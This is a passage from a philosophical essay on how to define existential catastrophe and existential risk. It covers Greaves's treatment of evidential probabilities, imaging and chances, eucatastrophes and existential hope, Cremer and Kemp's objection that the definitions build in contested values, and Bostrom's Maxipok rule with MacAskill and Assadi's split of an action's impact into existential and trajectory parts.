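Participants in the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report saw a practical danger in this. If discoveries can be catastrophes, it seems that we should protect our expected value by not investigating existential risks at all. Greaves replies that people could not gain anything this way. In the table, the documents have a 10 percent chance of turning up and lowering the expected value to 1. If people search and find nothing, which has a 90 percent chance, the expected value rises to about 78. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is

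0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 77.7 ≈ 70,

which is what they started with. Avoiding the bad news means giving up an equally important chance of good news.

Conditioning on an event can make it look like a catastrophe when people should welcome it. Suppose a comet will kill everyone unless astronomers find it in time, in which case there is a 30 percent chance of deflecting it. Finding the comet raises humanity's chance of survival from zero to 30 percent. But humanity will probably still die after the discovery, so conditioning on the discovery classifies it as an existential catastrophe.

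### How imaging avoids this

Newcomb's problem has the same gap between evidence and causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing 1,000 dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that they would take both. Taking only the opaque box is excellent evidence that the million is there, but does not cause it to be there. Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes yields 1,000 dollars more.

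Causal decision theorists conclude that one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and they need probabilities that reflect what an act brings about. One way to get them is imaging. Conditioning on an event discards the possibilities in which it does not happen. Imaging instead moves the probability of each of those possibilities to the most similar ones in which the event does happen, so it changes only what the event itself would change.

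A barometer illustrates the difference between conditioning and imaging. When the needle falls, a storm is probably coming, so conditioning on the fall raises the probability of a storm. Imaging on the fall leaves that probability unchanged, because pushing the needle down with a finger would not affect the weather.

In the table, imaging therefore leaves the chance that the regime is permanent at 30 percent. Finding documents cannot make a regime permanent, so the cases in which people could have overthrown it become cases in which they find misleading documents. The expected value stays at 70, so the discovery is not an existential catastrophe. Learning that the universe is small is not one either, and finding the comet counts as an improvement because it gives people a chance to deflect the comet.

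This result assumes that the discovery has no other effects. If misleading documents would persuade the resistance to give up in four out of five cases where it could have won, the expected value calculated by imaging falls from 70 to 14. The discovery would then rightly count as an existential catastrophe, because despair would have destroyed most of humanity's chance of freedom.

Philosophers who think one should take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem may be less willing to use imaging as a guide to choice, but they need not reject it here. One can think that evidence matters when choosing between boxes and still want to separate the effects of a disaster from the evidence that news of it provides.

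Greaves prefers a definition that combines evidential probabilities with imaging. Whether the takeover itself counts as an existential catastrophe under this definition depends on how one describes the event. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover, and that on ordinary people's evidence, a dictatorship of this kind has a 30 percent chance of being permanent if it takes power. Imaging on "a dictatorship takes power" lowers the expected value only to 70, which is too small a loss to be an existential catastrophe, while imaging on "a permanent dictatorship takes power" lowers it to 0. Greaves can say that the event in Secret lock-in was the arrival of a permanent dictatorship, but nobody outside the inner circle knows that this description is true.

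### Chances in the world

Probabilities that do not depend on anyone's evidence avoid this problem. Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities, partly so that bad news will not count as a catastrophe. Their report leaves open the difficult question of how to define them. In the online discussion, one of the two suggested imagining the probabilities of an outside observer who is "well-informed but not perfectly informed". The result then depends heavily on how much the observer knows. An observer who knew about the regime's AI would see the catastrophe at the moment of the takeover, but one who knew only what the newspapers printed would not.

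Greaves sets out an alternative definition based on objective chances. An existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value of humanity's future, calculated from these chances, is much lower at the later date than at the earlier one. In Secret lock-in, the chance that the regime will last is close to 100 percent as soon as its technology is in place, whatever people believe. The takeover is therefore an existential catastrophe, and the discovery is not, because it does not lower the chance of freedom any further.

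Greaves considers the chances that appear in higher-level descriptions of the world. We say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, even if we could predict the result from a complete description of the toss. Kennedy's estimate of the chance of nuclear war makes sense in the same way. The chances in the definition cannot be those of fundamental physics, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that will actually happen has had a probability of 100 percent all along, and no event ever changes the expected value.

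But there are many higher-level descriptions, and they can give different probabilities. A political scientist might find that one in five regimes of a certain type falls within a generation. A doctor who knows that the dictator has a weak heart and no successor might put the chance much higher. Greaves asks which description should decide whether a catastrophe has occurred. She allows that one level might be the right one, or that the concept might be relative to a level of description.

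She leans towards evidential probabilities because she finds this complication unhelpful, but she thinks others could reasonably choose chances. Evidential probabilities seem better for deciding what to prevent, since nobody can act on chances they have no evidence about. Chances are better for historians, who may want to say that the catastrophe happened on a certain day even though nobody could have known it then.

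### Catastrophes that people already know about

Evidential probabilities also cause problems when the definition is applied to past events. In Greaves's example, a permanent tyranny took over in 2010, everyone has known this ever since, and someone asks in 2023 whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 makes it certain that the takeover happened, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value, and the formula gives a loss of zero.

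She replies that whether something is an existential catastrophe is relative to a time. The takeover was an existential catastrophe relative to the evidence available before it happened or became inevitable. We likewise say that a house that cost a year's wages in 1950 was expensive then, even if the price looks tiny today.

Greaves adds that philosophers of science face a similar difficulty, the problem of old evidence. On a common view, evidence supports a theory by raising its probability. But astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it. Because they were already certain of the oddity, it seems that it could not have raised the theory's probability, though everyone agrees that it supported the theory. Greaves expects that whatever solves this problem will also solve the problem of old catastrophes. This is a reasonable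 hope, and in the meantime the reply about time accounts for most of what people want to say about such catastrophes.

### Short-lived astronomical suffering

Greaves imagines a sadist who tortures an astronomical number of people this century and then dies. The formula alone does not exclude this case, but the condition of permanence in her preferred definition does. Suppose that the rest of humanity's future is worth 10 up to the year 2200 and 90 after it, and that the torture is worth −100. The torture reduces the total value from 100 to 0, as much as if everyone died painlessly today. But the future from 2200 onwards is still worth 90, so the loss is not permanent.

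The condition also excludes much longer episodes than the brief one Greaves describes. If the torture lasted a million years and humanity then had a trillion good years left, its prospects afterwards would be as good as ever. Many people would find it hard to accept that a million years of torture was not an existential catastrophe only because it ended. Greaves defends the condition as a way to focus on realistic dangers, which is also the best defence in this case. The condition does not imply that suffering matters less if it ends.

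People who worry about such cases use the term suffering risk, or s-risk, for a risk of suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant compared with the suffering one would expect in the future anyway. *Venn diagrams* calls the event itself a suffering catastrophe and notes that it need not be an existential catastrophe. In an example the post cites from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on s-risks, suffering fills a quarter of the universe and happiness fills the rest.

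The suffering in this example lasts, so the permanence condition does not exclude it. The size of the loss depends on how much weight suffering gets. If a universe full of happiness is worth 100 and suffering counts as much as happiness, the mixed universe is worth 75 − 25 = 50. If suffering counts three times as much, the mixed universe is worth 75 − 3 × 25 = 0, no better than extinction. Someone who had expected a future worth 100 would then have lost all of that expected value.

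### Existential hope

Expected value can also rise. If people overthrow the dictatorship, expected value may rise from 1 back to 80 or more. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event that causes there to be "much more expected value after the event than before". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

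It is then natural to describe an escape from a tyranny by calling the takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves likes this description because it captures both that people should have done almost anything to prevent the takeover and that things turned out much better than they had reason to fear.

Several eucatastrophes may already have happened. Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest the origin of life and, to the extent that they were not inevitable, the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence. Inevitability matters because if life, for example, was bound to arise on Earth, the planet's expected value already included it, and its arrival added little. Greaves also suggests the industrial revolution. Possible future examples include settling space and building advanced AI that is friendly to humans.

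Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe two strategies. One is to reduce existential risk by trying to prevent particular threats, and the other is to increase existential hope by trying to prepare the world for whatever may come. The announcement of their report gives the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an example of the first and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example of the second. It adds that the institute also increases hope if it is trying to build safe AI.

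Greaves finds the link between preparation and hope obscure. If what may come is a series of dangers, then preparing for them reduces existential risk. She offers a simple model in which the future depends heavily on whether one good thing happens, such as a safe transition to advanced AI. In the table, the future is worth 100 if it happens and 10 if it doesn't, while extinction is worth 0:

| Chance of the good outcome | Expected value now | Change if it happens | Change if it fails to happen |
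|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | +590% | −31% |
| 50% | 55 | +82% | −82% |
| 95% | 95.5 | +5% | −90% |

If the chance of success is 50 percent, success would be a eucatastrophe and failure a catastrophe, so making success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. An action can do one without the other only when the outcome is already nearly certain. At 95 percent, success is close to what people expect, so there is much to lose and little to gain. At 5 percent, the reverse is true.

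This suggests that existential hope is most useful as a separate idea when prospects are poor. People living under the dictatorship have almost nothing left to protect, so advice to avoid further catastrophes would help them little. For people with a fairly good chance of a good future, most work that increases hope also reduces existential risk. One participant in the online discussion feared that the term might do harm by encouraging people to pursue their own eucatastrophes instead of cooperating to keep everyone safe.

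### Whether lost potential is the same thing

Greaves holds that if "potential" accounts for how likely each future is, defining existential risk by lost potential is equivalent to defining it by lost expected value. She would therefore drop "potential" from the official definition. A footnote by Carlsmith supports her case against considering only which futures remain possible. A totalitarian regime could choose a very good future if it wanted to, but only in the sense that a person at an upstairs window could jump out, even though they won't.

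Carlsmith also points out a drawback of using expected value: people have to make assumptions about how good the future is already likely to be. Imagine an optimist who gives humanity an 80 percent chance of a good future and a pessimist who gives it 2 percent. Both think that a certain tyranny would lower the chance to 1 percent, and both value every other future at 0. The optimist expects the tyranny to destroy almost 99 percent of expected value. The pessimist expects it to destroy exactly half, which doesn't count if an existential catastrophe has to destroy more than 50 percent. They therefore disagree about whether the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe, even though they agree about what life under it would be like.

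Carlsmith himself loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which civilisation "could realistically develop". The word "realistically" excludes remote possibilities without requiring anyone to calculate an expected value. The pessimist could accept that a good future was realistic before the tyranny but not afterwards. But someone still has to decide how probable a future must be to count as realistic, which is the same objection Greaves makes to the idea of "live" possibilities.

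The definitions differ more in what they compare the future with. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom as comparing it with the most optimistic potential humanity could reach, so that failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 but humanity can expect only 10, because it will probably never leave the Earth. If it never does, it has lost little or no expected value, since this is roughly what anyone would have predicted, but it has missed 90 percent of the value it could have achieved.

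Greaves's claim therefore holds well for an asteroid or a tyranny that strikes a civilisation with good prospects, because such an event destroys most of both humanity's expected value and its potential. The claim is weaker for a civilisation whose prospects were always poor. Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation includes a humanity that survives for millions of years and never does much better than today, even if that was the most likely outcome from the start. Under a definition by lost expected value, that history contains no catastrophe unless some event along the way made stagnation much more likely.

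## The objection that the definitions build in contested values

In *Democratising Risk* (posted in December 2021, with a revised version published in 2024), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the usual definitions of existential risk depend on value judgements that most people would not share. For example, anyone who calls permanent stagnation a catastrophe must think that progress would have made the future much better.

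### The argument and its premises

Cremer and Kemp criticise what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it is valuable to explore ways of living beyond the present human form, for example as genetically modified people or minds on computers. Total utilitarians think we should maximise the total well-being of everyone who ever lives. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future. Together, these beliefs imply that a future full of happy, enhanced beings would be so valuable that failing to reach it would be a disaster.

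Their argument against the definitions runs roughly as follows:

1. The standard definitions of existential risk rest on these three beliefs.
2. Few people hold all three.
3. Researchers who advise humanity as a whole should not rely on a single view that few people hold.
4. Researchers should therefore stop relying on these definitions.

Cremer and Kemp point out that the definitions by Bostrom (2013), Ord, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord all concern the loss of future value, not the suffering or death of people now alive. That is true, but caring about future value is a much weaker commitment than holding the three beliefs. Someone who wants her distant descendants to live in freedom cares about future value without being a transhumanist or a utilitarian.

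Cremer and Kemp also say that the techno-utopian approach is an "ideal type", a simplified model that individual writers fit to different degrees, just as countries can all be capitalist and still differ. This is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the first premise harder to establish. A belief can be typical of the school without being part of a particular definition, so one has to check each definition separately.

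### What the survey figures show

Both versions of *Democratising Risk* support the second premise with the same figures, mainly from two surveys. In one, 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong. Total utilitarians are a subset of consequentialists. In the other, a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of the 760 members who replied were male, and the median age was between 30 and 33.

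The first figure implies that fewer than a quarter of the philosophers surveyed could hold all three beliefs, but it doesn't measure the views of the public. It also concerns right action, while the definitions concern the value of outcomes. A philosopher may think it wrong to kill one person to save five and still think that five deaths are a worse outcome than one. A definition by lost value only requires her to compare outcomes, which she can do even though she rejects consequentialism.

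The transhumanist survey describes the members of an association and doesn't measure how many other people agree with them. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, and they give no figure for strong longtermism. They cite two studies of public attitudes, in which support for adding future people and agreement with experts on existential risk varied with context or with the wording of the questions.

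The second premise is still very plausible, because a combination of three views can't be more common than the rarest of them. Most of the dispute is therefore about the first premise and, to some extent, the third.

Cremer and Kemp accept that a view can be rare and true. They worry about relying on one such view when nobody knows which moral theory is right and the field is gaining influence. For example, a report by the UN Secretary-General has mentioned existential risks. One difficulty with this appeal to representation is that future people cannot answer surveys. Haydn Belfield stresses in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (2021) that they have no voice or vote in today's institutions. This is a good reason for somebody to speak on their behalf, but it doesn't tell us what they would want, and they may not want more technology.

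### A society that lasts a billion years

Suppose humanity settles into a just and sustainable society that lasts a billion years without major new technology. Cremer and Kemp object that Bostrom's approach classes both this future and extinction in a nuclear war as existential catastrophes. They say many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent.

Two outcomes can both be existential catastrophes and differ greatly in size, just as burglary and murder are both crimes. But the example is still a problem for Bostrom, because most people would not expect a just society that lasts a billion years to count as an existential catastrophe at all.

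Such a society would be harder to sustain than it sounds. Kritika Maheshwari, who reviewed *The Precipice* in *If Now Isn’t the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, reports Ord's estimate that natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction each century. A billion years is 10 million centuries. To have an even chance of lasting that long, a society must face a risk *r* per century such that

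(1 − *r*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5,

which makes *r* about 1 in 14 million. It would therefore have to reduce the natural risk roughly 1,400-fold. Ord maintains that giving up all further technology would ensure our destruction by natural hazards. Cremer and Kemp reply that they have seen no convincing analysis to show that present technology and redirected resources could not protect us. They also see no reason why people could not develop defences against asteroids without developing every dangerous invention as well.

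If the society does manage to protect itself, the definitions give different results:

| Definition | Is this an existential catastrophe? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Not while the society lasts, though its end may be | Whether people could have left the Earth before it became uninhabitable |
| Bostrom's, with technological maturity as the standard | Yes | Whether humanity could have reached maturity |
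| Ord's, by lost potential | Only if people can no longer change course | How much better the alternatives were |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, by lost expected value | Only if an event removes most of the expected value | How good the society is compared with the other likely futures |

Even if someone considers the society a great loss, it may not involve a catastrophe under the last definition, because never settling another planet is what Greaves calls a "non-event".

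For a total utilitarian, the loss could be enormous. If 10 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, the society will contain 10¹⁷ lives over its whole history. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) reports Bostrom's estimate that 10²³ biological humans could live in each century if people settled the large group of galaxies around our own. One century of that future would contain a million times as many lives as the society's entire history, so even a small chance of that future would account for nearly all the expected value. The calculation counts only biological people, so it doesn't require transhumanism.

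Much weaker assumptions are enough to make extinction a terrible loss. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10¹⁶ future people if humanity stays on Earth. Someone who gave each of them only 1 percent of the weight of a person alive today would still count the equivalent of 10¹⁴ present lives, more than 10,000 times today's population. This person must think that the value of future lives adds up, but can still consider the billion-year society a splendid outcome, because it contains all the lives that an earthbound future could offer.

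### Torres's charge and Belfield's reply

Torres makes a harsher version of the charge in a short book against longtermism. In Belfield's summary, Torres claims that longtermism assumes total utilitarianism, gives weight to vast numbers of simulated people, and is committed to transhumanism and settling space. Torres argues that Bostrom built these commitments into the definition of existential risk by counting every future that falls short of technological maturity as an existential catastrophe.

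The historical evidence comes from Beard and Torres, who trace Bostrom's 2002 account to total utilitarianism and transhumanism. They note that in each of his four classes of existential risk, humanity fails to reach a stable technological maturity. They also distinguish two later "waves" of research. The first grew out of longtermism and the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The second studies how global systems fail and focuses less on ethics. So even on their account, not everyone who now uses the term shares the values behind the original definition.

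Belfield accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denies that they apply to Ord. Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential without saying what people should do with it, and his case for protecting the future also draws on obligations to the past and on virtue. Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its potential. Belfield says that if people then decided never to leave the Earth or become posthuman, longtermists would not necessarily consider humanity's potential destroyed, since the decision would be "simply one choice as to how to spend that potential".

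This is a good reply for a society that chooses its way of life after long thought, but not for one that drifts into that way of life or whose founders hastily make it irreversible. Ord is more open than Bostrom about where humanity should end up, but he too would count an irreversible end to technological progress as an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds what we have now.

Belfield's contrast also applies more to Bostrom's classification than to his one-sentence definition, because only the classification makes technological maturity the test. The definition uses the phrase "desirable future development", and a reader could think that the billion-year society is as desirable as any development could be.

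### Whether "value" means technology in practice

Cremer and Kemp make five objections to the definitions. They grant that Ord's definition and the one by expected value are neutral in theory, because each leaves its key term undefined. In practice, they argue, people define these terms by reference to technology. The last chapter of *The Precipice* presents expansion into space as part of humanity's potential. Ord also counts unrecoverable collapse, which Cremer and Kemp take to mean a permanent return to life without agriculture, as an existential catastrophe. They ask why fulfilling our potential should require farming, cities, writing or states. People who care most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent.

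The best reply is that an author's examples are not part of the definition. An egalitarian can accept Ord's definition and argue that humanity could fulfil its potential as free and equal foragers. She would disagree with Ord about the value of that life while still using "existential catastrophe" in the same sense.

Even someone who does not admire technology has a reason to worry about collapse, since foragers could not deflect an asteroid. At Ord's rate of natural risk, they would last about a million years on average, a thousandth as long as the billion-year society. Someone who cares about equality might want an equal society to last longer than that.

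The billion-year society is a better example for Cremer and Kemp than collapse because it doesn't have this weakness. It could be a catastrophe only because of what people never achieve or how many people never live. Here their objection is right about Bostrom's classification, which uses technology as its official standard. The objection also gives readers a reason to be wary of Ord's examples, but it doesn't count against the wording of his definition or of the expected-value definition.

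### The Long Reflection

Cremer and Kemp also object that humanity has to know what its potential is before it can identify threats to it. Ord wants humanity to reach "existential security", a state in which existential risk is very low, before beginning the Long Reflection. But if the Long Reflection is supposed to settle what humanity's potential is, it seems to come too late to help humanity decide what to protect.

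*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects early descriptions of the idea. A research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford describes a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out "what is ultimately of value". The philosopher William MacAskill imagines 10 billion people debating the question for 10,000 years. He compares this to a person who thinks for a few minutes before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years left, 10,000 years is 0.001 percent of that time.

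People can protect something before they agree on what it is worth. Cremer and Kemp largely concede this for extinction. They say that an asteroid would eliminate many plausibly good options and that most people would agree that extinction should be avoided, but they expect much less agreement about anything else.

In harder cases, one can treat uncertainty about values like uncertainty about facts. Suppose people think there is a 30 percent chance that careful reflection would show that staying on Earth forever is an enormous loss. Making the billion-year society irreversible today would carry a 30 percent risk of existential catastrophe. The risk would be much lower if the society remained free to change its mind. One can therefore judge the irreversible version riskier without knowing how the reflection would end.

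But this figure will depend on people's values. A total utilitarian might say 90 percent and an environmentalist 5 percent. They can agree to keep the question open and still disagree about how much to sacrifice to do so.

Even keeping options open suits some values better than others. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that people who mainly want to prevent suffering gain little from leaving decisions to wise and careful descendants, because a future run by such descendants would probably avoid most of the suffering anyway. The worst suffering is more likely in futures that go wrong before anyone has had time to reflect. Gloor accepts that keeping options open has some value for these people, but less than its advocates often suppose.

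MacAskill's version isn't neutral about technology either, because he expects humanity to have far more technological power and intelligence during the Reflection than it has now. The billion-year society could hold a long debate, but not under those conditions. This supports Cremer and Kemp's objection, although the basic idea of the Reflection requires only time, safety and the freedom to change course.

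The problem of timing affects Ord's definition most, because it needs an account of potential that he postpones. The problem also affects the word "desirable" in Bostrom's definition, unless one accepts maturity as the standard. People can apply the expected-value definition now by assigning probabilities to different moral views, and the definition based on extinction requires no account of potential.

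### Whether safety requires a choice between values

Cremer and Kemp think humanity almost certainly cannot become safe without first choosing between conflicting values. Ord describes potential as the whole set of possible futures, but he also wants to avoid dystopias, and one has to know what is morally valuable to recognise a dystopia.

Maheshwari finds the same difficulty in Ord's account. If our potential consists of every future still open to us, it includes futures full of genocide and war. Extinction would then be bad partly because it prevents those futures. She suggests either counting only good futures as potential or saying that extinction is bad because we lose our positive potential. Either change solves the problem, but only for someone who already has a view about which futures are good.

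Judging policies involves similar choices. A transhumanist may think it risky to slow technological progress, while others may see more danger in speeding it up. Suppose a worldwide ban on dangerous research would probably lead to the billion-year society. Many people would welcome this as safe, but on Bostrom's classification the ban would cause an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp describe this as a trap in which humanity must either develop technologies so dangerous that only constant surveillance could contain them, or stop and never reach maturity.

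Belfield suggests speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which works as long as people can tell the two apart in time. He prefers this to a general halt because he assumes a halt would be hard or impossible. That assumption is about politics and economics, so people can examine it without first agreeing on what a good future is.

A more general reply is to start where different values overlap. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend that researchers identify dystopias that are unacceptable under most theories of value, and separate risks that threaten almost everyone's values from risks that matter only on a particular view of our potential. A definition could count an event as an existential catastrophe only if it would be one on nearly every widely held view. A permanent tyranny that impoverished almost everyone would probably qualify, but the billion-year society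 would not.

The overlap is less helpful when reducing the risk of one disaster raises the risk of another. For example, a surveillance system might lower the chance of extinction this century by two percentage points but raise the chance of permanent tyranny by two. Everyone may agree that both outcomes are terrible and still disagree about whether to install the system, because they disagree about which outcome is worse. Changing the definition would not settle this. If existential risk meant only the risk of extinction, the system would appear to reduce it, but only because the definition left out tyranny.

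So this objection applies to any definition that people use to choose between policies, including the narrow one that Cremer and Kemp find easiest to defend. As a criticism of the wording, it applies mainly to Ord's definition, and only if one takes "potential" to mean all possible futures, good and bad.

### Values behind neutral wording

Cremer and Kemp think Bostrom's definition has one advantage over the more abstract ones, because his transhumanist values are explicit and readers can reject them. A researcher who refers only to "value" may bring in moral assumptions without noticing.

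The reply is that a definition can refer to whatever is valuable without saying what that is. A law can require a court to act in a child's best interests without listing them. Two judges can disagree about what is best for a particular child and still understand the law in the same way. Greaves uses "value" in this way, and allows that a large enough loss of something other than well-being could count as an existential catastrophe.

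The billion-year society shows how the same formula can serve people with different values. Suppose humanity has a 40 percent chance of early extinction, a 30 percent chance of becoming this society and a 30 percent chance of settling the galaxy. A treaty then makes the society certain and permanent. Three people score extinction at 0 but disagree about the other two futures:

| What the person values | The society | A settled galaxy | Expected value before | Expected value after | Change |
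|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total number of good lives | 1 | 1,000,000 | About 300,000 | 1 | −99.9997% |
| Both numbers and justice | 80 | 200 | 84 | 80 | −5% |
| Justice, however many people there are | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 | +67% |

The first person judges the treaty to be an existential catastrophe, while the third judges it to be a great improvement, because it removes the danger of extinction and takes away nothing she cares about. All three use the same definition, and the table shows exactly where they disagree. A researcher who published only the first person's verdict would hide the values behind it, but could fix this by publishing the scores as well.

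This neutrality has limits. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. If someone went further and valued only the lives of people now alive, a war that killed 60 percent of them could destroy more than half of the value at stake. Under the basic formula, that war would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity recovered within a century. The calculation would still be possible, but it would no longer separate existential catastrophes from other global ones.

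Cremer and Kemp's first premise is therefore true in a weaker form. The expected-value definition works as intended only for people who think much of what matters lies in the future. These people far outnumber total utilitarians, and they include the admirers of art and science whom Parfit describes, as well as some people who reject strong longtermism. For example, a doctor might agree that extinction would destroy most of the value there could ever be and still think her first duty is to her current patients.

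Definitions based on extinction can also depend on unstated values, as Greaves's choice of "intelligent, sentient life" shows. Cremer and Kemp would rather study the fate of *Homo sapiens*, which they consider easier to investigate scientifically. This avoids her choice of properties but again raises the case of a species that ends by evolving into a wiser one. Anyone who calls that outcome a disaster, or denies that it is one, needs a moral argument.

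### Whether the terms are too vague to use

The last of the five objections concerns replication. Two teams assessing the same danger should be able to reach the same result, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that they could with any of the three definitions. They ask how much potential or expected value must be lost, and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. They also ask how probable an event must be before it is a "legitimate" existential risk, and how to compare the risk with the benefits of running it.

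Some of these questions fall outside the definition. A council that knows what "fatal accident" means must still decide how likely one must be before it closes a road, and how to weigh the danger against drivers' convenience. The questions about severity and permanence do concern the definition, but a team that needs an exact threshold, which Greaves deliberately leaves vague, can choose one and publish it.

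That would solve only the smaller part of the problem. In the treaty example, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changes nobody's verdict, but changing the scores changes the verdict from catastrophe to improvement. Two teams that used the same scores and the same threshold could replicate each other's classification without agreeing that the scores were right, much as two accountants can apply the same tax rules while disagreeing about whether they are fair.

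A participant in the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report made a similar point. He thought their definition was true but needed translation before it had any practical meaning, and he preferred Bostrom's because it was more practical and worked with many systems of value. Bostrom's classification is easier to apply to the billion-year society, since one needs to know only whether the society could have reached technological maturity. But Cremer and Kemp consider that standard partisan, so making the definition less vague in this way also makes its values more contested.

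The objection is strongest against definitions based on potential or expected value when their authors give no threshold and don't explain what they value. Cremer and Kemp concede that any inclusive definition will be somewhat ambiguous, so they cannot consistently demand a definition with no ambiguity.

### Separating the ethics from the risks

Instead of offering a better definition, Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the subject into four:

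- **Extinction ethics** is the study of whether, and why, human extinction would be good or bad.
- **Existential ethics** is the study of what is good or bad about different forms of society, now and in the distant future.
- **Catastrophic risk** is the study of what causes global catastrophes and how likely they are.
- **Extinction risk** is the study of what makes human extinction more likely, including global catastrophes.

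They think the two kinds of risk suit scientific methods, while the two kinds of ethics are mainly philosophical. The division would also help readers see which of an author's conclusions depend on moral views.

This proposal is useful and less opposed to the standard definitions than it may seem. Greaves keeps an evaluative definition but also thinks scientists can study particular dangers in less value-laden terms.

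However, the four areas omit the probability of a bloodless but permanent tyranny, which fits neither kind of risk as people usually define them. A fifth area could cover the chances of specified kinds of lock-in, though choosing which kinds to study would require a value judgement.

Cremer and Kemp want surveys and citizens' assemblies to play a large part in making the moral judgements, and they think policies that would expose ordinary citizens to risk should require those citizens' approval. They argue that diverse groups make fewer mistakes and are less likely to accept extreme sacrifices. Assemblies could show which futures people today would accept and where their values overlap, but they could not consult the people who would live in those futures. They too would therefore have reason to avoid irreversible choices.

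Under this division, people could study the billion-year society without first deciding whether it is an existential catastrophe. Extinction risk researchers could estimate how long it would survive asteroids and volcanoes, while philosophers and citizens debated whether its justice makes up for the achievements and lives it gives up. But a government deciding whether to sign the treaty that makes this society permanent would need both answers, and would have to weigh the society's safety against what it gives up.

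## The objection to putting existential risk before all else

Under Maxipok, a government in this position would choose whatever made an existential catastrophe least likely, without weighing safety against anything else. People can reject that rule and still accept any of the definitions discussed so far, so it is a separate question whether a good objection to the rule is also an objection to the concept of existential risk.

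### Bostrom's rule of thumb

The name is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", and Bostrom counts any outcome as OK if it avoids existential catastrophe. He argues for the rule from the size of the future. Even if humanity never leaves the Earth, at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on it. Lowering the chance of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth

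10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸,

or a hundred million lives. In an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had concluded that for one kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

He was more careful in 2013. He recommended Maxipok only for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and called it "at best" a rule of thumb, because there are clearly other moral ends than preventing existential catastrophe. It is meant to help people set priorities, since altruism is too scarce to waste on projects that do little good. He also distinguished it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out extinction entirely, so under maximin we would assume it was imminent and spend our remaining time enjoying ourselves.

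Bostrom added another limit in a 2013 reply to Nick Beckstead, which *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful for choosing what to do if many lie in between.

This limit matters because the argument from size applies to any lasting change. If 10¹⁶ people will live, making all their lives 1 percent better is worth as much as 10¹⁴ additional lives. The size of the future shows that preventing a catastrophe is enormously valuable, but not that it is more valuable than everything else people could do for the future.

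### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi (2026) base their argument on this gap in *Against Maxipok*, a post summarising their paper *Beyond Existential Risk*. They expect that people alive today may see several decisions that later generations cannot undo, such as the design of a world government, the legal rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space. People could try to delay such decisions, for instance by writing treaties that lapse unless governments renew them, or improve them, for instance by keeping any one country or company from controlling the most powerful AI. Either could make the future somewhat better without preventing a catastrophe.

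To compare these efforts with reducing existential risk, MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action into two parts. They start from a baseline in which one simply wastes the time or money one has. Let P₀ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe in the baseline, and K₀ the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. P₁ and K₁ are the same quantities if one takes the action. If a future after a catastrophe is worth 0, the action's overall impact is

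(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The part before the plus sign is the existential impact, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The rest is the trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

Their main example is a strong world government. Advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone, and the chance that one of them does so this century is 1 percent. A world government would reduce that chance to zero. But it would also make civilisation permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and so reduce its value at all future times by 5 percent. If a future without the government is worth 100 and there are no other existential risks, the impact of creating it is

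(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4.

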